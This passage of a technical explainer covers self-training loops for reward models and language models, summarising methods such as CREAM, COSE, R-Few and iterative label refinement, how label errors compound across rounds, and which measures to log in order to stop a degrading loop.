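Mixing model families improved the smaller models by about one point. Among the larger models, two Qwen models did better than a mixed pair, so model quality seems to matter at least as much as variety. These tests do not settle the shared-error objection, because all the models learned from the same human labels, and any consistent bias in those labels could affect both families.

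Peng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Golden Teacher*, went further by pairing two models that use different information. They classified documents in a network, such as research papers linked by citations, using only a few labelled examples per class. Llama 3 8B read the text, while a graph neural network relied heavily on the links between documents. On a set of computer science papers, the language model was wrong about half the time, regardless of how many links a paper had. The graph network was wrong on about 85% of papers with one link and 65% of papers with many.

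In each round, both models label the same batch, and each trains on the other's most confident labels. The share of labels they keep rises over the rounds because both models start out weak, which makes their early labels less reliable. This is the reverse of Han and colleagues' schedule. With three labelled papers per class, the language model reached 69.9% accuracy. The best earlier method, in which a fixed graph network checks the language model's labels, reached 62.2%. On a set of medical papers, accuracy was 91.3% when both models kept learning and 76.7% when the graph network stopped learning after the initial training.

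The method also produces preference pairs. If the language model's answer differs from the graph network's in one round, and the language model then changes its answer so that the two agree in the next, the new answer becomes the chosen response and the old one the rejected response. Training the language model on these pairs with DPO added about two points on the medical papers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the language model has just trained on the graph network's labels and may have copied a mistake. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's confident errors can persist from round to round.

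This was a classification task, and preference pairs have no citation links. If one judge only reads the responses, a comparable second model might run the code in them or look up their factual claims.

### The cost of a second model

Training two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models together took 2.6 times as much computation as training one, twice as much memory and 2.2 times as long. Calculating a pair's loss takes one unit of computation and learning from it takes about two more, so ordinary training uses three units per pair. When two models train together, each uses one unit to score every pair and three to train on each of the 80% that remain, an average of 3.4 units per original pair. That makes 6.8 units for both models, and the sorting pass adds one more, for a total of 7.8, or 2.6 times the three units of ordinary training.

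The pair of small models scored higher on RewardBench than a single larger model that took a similar amount of computation. The pair reached 77.2%, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took 2.33 times the computation of the 3-billion one, reached 73.0%. Only one of the two small models is needed after training, so running it also takes less computation than running the larger model.

Repeated rounds take more computing time. On a single A100 graphics processor, each round of Peng and colleagues' method took about 26 minutes, and DPO added another five minutes every second round. Ten rounds took nearly five hours, mostly because the language model had to label new data and train again each time.

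## Repeating the loop without reinforcing its errors

Each round of self-training changes the model that labels the data for the next round. Wrong labels can therefore produce more wrong labels later, even if every round uses a sensible filter or loss. A developer can slow this by comparing successive models, adding trusted data or restarting from an earlier model. These methods work better with a regular check against labels from outside the loop.

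### How a label error carries over

In CREAM, Wang and colleagues describe each round of self-training as two steps that lower the same loss. The first step uses the model's implicit reward to label the response it already prefers in each pair as the better one. The second step trains the model on those labels, which tends to widen the gap in implicit reward between the two responses.

In the Titanic example, the model preferred the 1915 answer by a margin of 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.62. If training widens the margin to 1.5, the model will give the same wrong label to a similar pair with a confidence of 0.82, although it has received no new evidence about the date.

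Wang and colleagues prove that the two-step process converges. If the loss is $L_0$ at the start of a round, $L_1$ after relabelling and $L_2$ after training, then

$$L_2 \le L_1 \le L_0.$$

If the response pairs stay fixed, neither relabelling nor training can raise the loss. Since the loss also cannot fall below zero, it converges. But a low loss does not mean that the labels are correct. Reversing every label and every preference of the model leaves the loss unchanged, so a model that always preferred the worse response could converge just as well. In practice, the model writes new responses every round, so the loss can rise.

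Self-labelling can still improve a model, because the model learns patterns that similar pairs share. If 60% of the labels on one type of question are right, the average push is towards the better responses, and the next model may label more than 60% correctly. If only 40% are right, the push goes the other way. As an illustration, suppose that the margins for each type of question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that each round doubles the average margin without changing the spread:

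| Type of question | Correct labels at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin starts at 0.25 (80% of prompts) | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Average margin starts at −0.25 (20% of prompts) | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| All prompts | 56% | 61% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises from 56% to 70% while accuracy on a fifth of the prompts falls sharply, so a developer who tracked only the average would think the loop was working.

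### CREAM and the agreement between successive models

CREAM rests on the idea that successive models will often disagree about two responses of similar quality, because chance in training can tip the ranking either way. The method measures this disagreement and softens the labels to match:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The developer ranks them by the current model's implicit reward, measured against the initial model.
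3. The developer ranks the same responses by the implicit reward of the previous round's model.
4. For each prompt, Kendall's tau compares the two rankings. If the rankings agree on $a$ pairs of responses and disagree on $b$, then $\tau = (a-b)/(a+b)$.
5. The consistency rate, $C$, is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts.
6. The current model's highest- and lowest-ranked responses to each prompt become the chosen and rejected responses, and training minimises $C\,L(w,l) + (1-C)\,L(l,w)$.

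$C$ is the average share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. For example, five responses make ten pairs, and if the two models agree on eight of them, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $(\tau+1)/2$ is 0.8, the share of pairs they agree on. The loss uses label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1-C$.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 3,400 human-written examples, then ran two rounds of preference training. Most of the prompts came from the training sets of five tests of knowledge and reasoning, without the answers. Before the preference rounds, Llama 2 averaged 49.35% accuracy on those tests and Llama 3 averaged 80.24%.

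| Method | Llama 2, one round | Llama 2, two rounds | Llama 3, one round | Llama 3, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 48.00% | 40.08% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Smoothing with a hand-picked $C$ | 48.22% | 49.95% | 80.89% | 81.29% |
| CREAM | 48.83% | 50.51% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| External reward model, aided by the tests' answers | 58.86% | 59.35% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

CREAM prevented Llama 2's collapse but improved on the starting model by only about one point, whereas better labels improved on it by ten. Most of the protection for Llama 2 came from smoothing in general, since a hand-picked $C$ did almost as well as one measured from the rankings. For Llama 3, measuring $C$ added about two points.

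The difference grew when Wang and colleagues continued with Llama 3 for three more rounds:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

Plain self-rewarding performed best after one round. CREAM peaked after three rounds, then declined slowly and by much less than plain self-rewarding did.

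CREAM smooths the label of a mislabelled pair as much as that of a clear and correct one, because $C$ is an average over the dataset. Giving each prompt its own $C$ lowered Llama 3's result after two rounds from 83.37% to 82.24%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to random variation, which averaging reduces. A single prompt provides only ten comparisons, all among the same five responses, so the comparisons overlap.

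Two successive models can also agree and both be wrong. By the second round, $C$ had risen to 0.92, which amounts to assuming that 8% of labels are wrong, yet the models ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. Part of the gap may arise because a model's best and worst responses are easier to tell apart than the test pairs. But the newer model learned from the older one's labels, so it probably inherited many of its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues instead compared Llama 2's rankings with those of an external reward model, Llama 2's average after one round rose from 48.8% to 50.2%. The change made no real difference to Llama 3.

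In the first round, the previous model is the initial model. Its implicit reward is zero for every response because the method measures rewards against that same model. Wang and colleagues use its plain log-probability instead, so the two rankings may disagree for reasons unrelated to label quality. Their paper gives two values of $C$ for this round, 0.73 and 0.39. At 0.39, the reversed order would get more weight than the model's own ranking. The theory behind the loss only allows values between 0.5 and 1, so a developer should not let $C$ fall below 0.5.

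### Changing the filter as the reward model learns

A reward model that labels its own training data faces the same feedback, and a selection rule that suits a weak model may stop being useful as it improves. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, therefore change the rule during training. They train a reward model on 15% of the human labels in a dataset, and it then estimates the probability that each response in the remaining pairs is good. The selection works as follows:

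- If enough pairs have one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, keep those pairs. For HH-RLHF, "enough" means about 600.
- Otherwise, keep pairs whose two scores differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad.
- If neither rule finds enough pairs, stop.

The researchers add the selected pairs to those from earlier rounds and train again. Across four datasets and three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points and ended 0.3 points below that of models trained on all the human labels. The first round added 4.5 points on average. The second round added the least and made Llama 2 13B worse on UltraFeedback. Accuracy improved again in the third round, after the switch to the other rule.

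This pattern suggests that adding easy pairs eventually stops helping. The switch may not be essential, though, since He and colleagues' fixed threshold also came close to full human labelling. The opening rule is also loose, because scores of 0.56 and 0.44 pass it. A wrong label that passes stays in the training data permanently, whereas He and colleagues' model relabelled the whole pool every round and could correct its earlier errors.

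Huang and colleagues offer a proof that the reward model's accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that more than half of the confident labels are right in every round, but the conclusion doesn't follow even then. If 45% of the confident labels are wrong and the errors follow a pattern, training on them could easily harm a model that is already 70% accurate.

### Confidence weights when the model also writes the questions

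In some loops the model writes the prompts as well, which gives errors another way in. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, have a single model write a question, check that the question is valid, answer it and judge the answer. Their method, COSE, uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs and gives each answer the training weight

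$$w = \text{clip}(v\,c_V\,c_J,\ 0.1,\ 1).$$

Here $v$ is the model's quality score for the question, $c_V$ is its confidence in that score, and $c_J$ is its confidence in its judgement of the answer. The clip function keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1.

In one of their examples, a 240-litre tank fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks 4 litres a minute. The model's answer for the time to fill it is 20 minutes, but the correct answer is 30. With $v = 0.51$, $c_V = 0.62$ and $c_J = 0.31$, the wrong answer gets the minimum weight of 0.1. A correct answer to another question gets 0.67, so the mistake has about a seventh as much influence.

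Such low confidence would be rare with the formula in the paper. COSE calculates the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction at each token and averages $1 - H/\log|V|$ over the whole judgement, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If $|V|$ is 150,000 and the judge is evenly split between "correct" and "incorrect", the confidence at that token is still 0.94. For the average to be 0.31, the model would have to be as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,700 tokens. In practice, the values would cluster near 1 and the weight would depend mostly on $v$. A developer could avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

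COSE also stores its questions and reuses some more often than others, with a priority proportional to

$$v\,c_V \max\big(4p(1-p),\ 0.1\big),$$

where $p$ is the average judged score of the answers. This favours questions that the model gets right about half the time. But if the judge is only guessing, the average score will also be near one half, so the rule can favour questions that the judge cannot mark.

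When Wei and colleagues removed the confidence weights, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on maths tests fell from 81.4% to 68.9%. This is weak evidence because some of the paper's scores are hard to believe. For example, they report that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 30% to 83% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also warn that confidently wrong judgements may still reinforce errors over many rounds.

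### Mixing in trusted data every round

Reusing trusted data adds outside information, unlike reusing questions that the model wrote. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tested this with two initially identical models. One writes reasoning questions and the other learns to answer them. Without human data, the second model's most frequent answer is treated as correct. Yu and colleagues report that such loops tend to plateau quickly or get worse, as the questions become less varied and the models' biases grow.

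Their method, R-Few, draws on 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a dataset of 232,000 examples from the web. The question writer sees up to five of these examples in its prompt, and the answering model trains on both human and generated questions, with extra weight on the human ones. In both groups, the method selects questions of middling difficulty. The averages over nine tests were:

| Training | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
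|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Self-training without human data | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Trained on all of WebInstruct | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The human examples may help because they keep the loop from reinforcing its errors or simply because they are good training data, and these averages cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The experiment also used answers to reasoning questions, not preference labels.

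For preference pairs, a simple calculation shows how much trusted data a loop needs. Suppose trusted pairs carry a share $\rho$ of the training weight on some topic and a share $\varepsilon$ of the model's own labels there are wrong. At the start of training, the average push is towards the better responses only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If trusted pairs make up 5% of a topic's data and count double, they carry about 9.5% of the weight ($\rho \approx 0.095$), which is enough to outweigh the model's wrong labels only if fewer than about 55% of its labels are wrong. If 60% are wrong, trusted pairs need about 17% of the weight. A small trusted set spread evenly over all topics can therefore fail to correct the worst ones. The developer should concentrate it where audits find the most errors, and should use separate trusted pairs for training and for measuring accuracy.

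### Restarting from the initial model

When each round of self-training continues from the last model, errors can carry over through both the model's parameters and the data. Restarting each round from the initial model prevents errors from carrying over through the parameters, though they can still do so through the data.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repeated training on model output amplifies a model's traits. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a cynical view of people, and then repeatedly trained models on the previous model's output. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the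 score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

With supervised fine-tuning from a fresh start each round, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 runs when the models trained on free-form documents, and it was rare and hard to reproduce when they trained on chat responses. One combination of settings amplified superstitious optimism with 24 initial examples, but the trait faded with 26. None of ten repeats of the 24-example run with different random seeds reproduced the increase. These results count against the view that any bias in a loop will keep growing, although Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study that gave it some support, in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained on its own articles.

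DPO gave a different result. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When training continued from the latest model, traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, this growth mostly disappeared. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait still grew but stopped growing after the second round.

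The labels in these experiments always favoured the latest model's response instead of coming from a judge that makes errors, so they resemble a consistent bias in favour of whatever the model already does. A self-rewarding loop would create the same pressure if its judge gave higher scores to responses with the trait, but random labelling errors would not push in one direction. The tests were also fairly small, with 12 questions per trait.

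For a DPO loop, restarting is still a sensible default, because it removes one of the two routes for passing on bias and takes little extra compute. But if the latest model labels the pairs for a restarted model, its bias still passes on through the labels. Roe and colleagues also found that a model can change a great deal without an obvious drop in quality. In their continuing DPO runs, GPT-4o-mini still rated the text as fairly coherent, although the average sentence had become very short by the fourth round.

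### Improving demonstrations instead of preferences

When both the example answers and the preference labels are unreliable, a developer may get better results by using the labels to correct the answers than by running DPO on them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had small models write example answers for larger models and compare the larger models' responses. The tasks were school-level maths, database queries and following instructions safely. Fine-tuning on the flawed answers made the larger models better than their small supervisors, but several subsequent rounds of DPO on the small models' comparisons added little or nothing.

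Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO fitted the errors in the comparisons when the penalty was weak, and a strong penalty kept the model from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes in the example answers. DPO helped when the comparisons were always right. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, it also helped at 45% noise, but those errors had no consistent direction, whereas a small model's mistakes usually follow a pattern.

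Their alternative, iterative label refinement, works on the example answers:

1. Split the answers into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round. If more qualify, take those with the highest confidence.
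5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the updated dataset, and repeat.

This method beat DPO in all four combinations of model and task. A wrong comparison probably does less harm here, because it replaces an answer with a worse one but does not train the model to avoid the better one. The limit on replacements and the fresh start each round also slow the spread of errors.

A test with people gave a similar result. Refinement kept improving the model over two rounds, while DPO either improved it slowly or levelled off, depending on the strength of the penalty. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a random forest as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

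Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. But if 60% of the old answers and 40% of the new ones are right, and the errors are independent, the supervisor must choose correctly more than about 69% of the time for the data to improve. When the researchers replaced answers without comparing them first, the model got worse. Refinement therefore still needs a judge that the loop does not train, and it suits tasks where the model can imitate a good answer.

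### What to log each round

Two kinds of check work together. A fixed trusted set, which never enters training, makes the rounds comparable. A fresh audit of the pairs selected for the next round detects errors in the model's new responses, which may no longer resemble those in the trusted set. The developer should break both down by topic, and record three cheaper measures as well:

| Measure | Reason to stop or pause |
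|---|---|
| Accuracy on the fixed trusted set | It falls two rounds in a row, or drops below the best earlier round by more than the margin of error |
| Error rate in the fresh audit | It rises by more than the margin of error, or passes 50% on any topic |
| Share of pairs kept | It rises at a fixed threshold while the audited error rate also rises |
| Distribution of confidence | More labels move close to 1 while trusted accuracy stays flat or falls |
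| Response and sentence length | Responses keep getting longer, or sentences suddenly get much shorter |

Waiting for a second fall keeps a single chance fall from ending the loop, and it would have done little harm in Wang and colleagues' longer experiment. If test accuracy had been the trusted measure, plain self-rewarding would have stopped after round 3, before the large drops in accuracy, and gone back to the model from round 1. CREAM would have stopped after round 5 and gone back to the model from round 3.

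Here is an invented log with 200 audited pairs per round:

| Round | Pairs kept | Average confidence | Audited error | Average length | Trusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.74 | 18% | 210 words | 71% |
| 2 | 52% | 0.80 | 17% | 235 words | 74% |
| 3 | 66% | 0.87 | 22% | 310 words | 73% |
| 4 | 79% | 0.93 | 29% | 420 words | 69% |

In round 2, the model kept more pairs because it had improved. In round 3, confidence and length rose but accuracy did not. Audited error rose 5 points, which is within its margin of about 8 points, so the round 3 results are a reason to pause and check whether the errors are concentrated in pairs where the longer response won. By round 4, audited error is 12 points higher than in round 2 and trusted accuracy has fallen twice. The developer should stop, return to the model from round 2, and discard the labels from rounds 3 and 4 before the next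 run.
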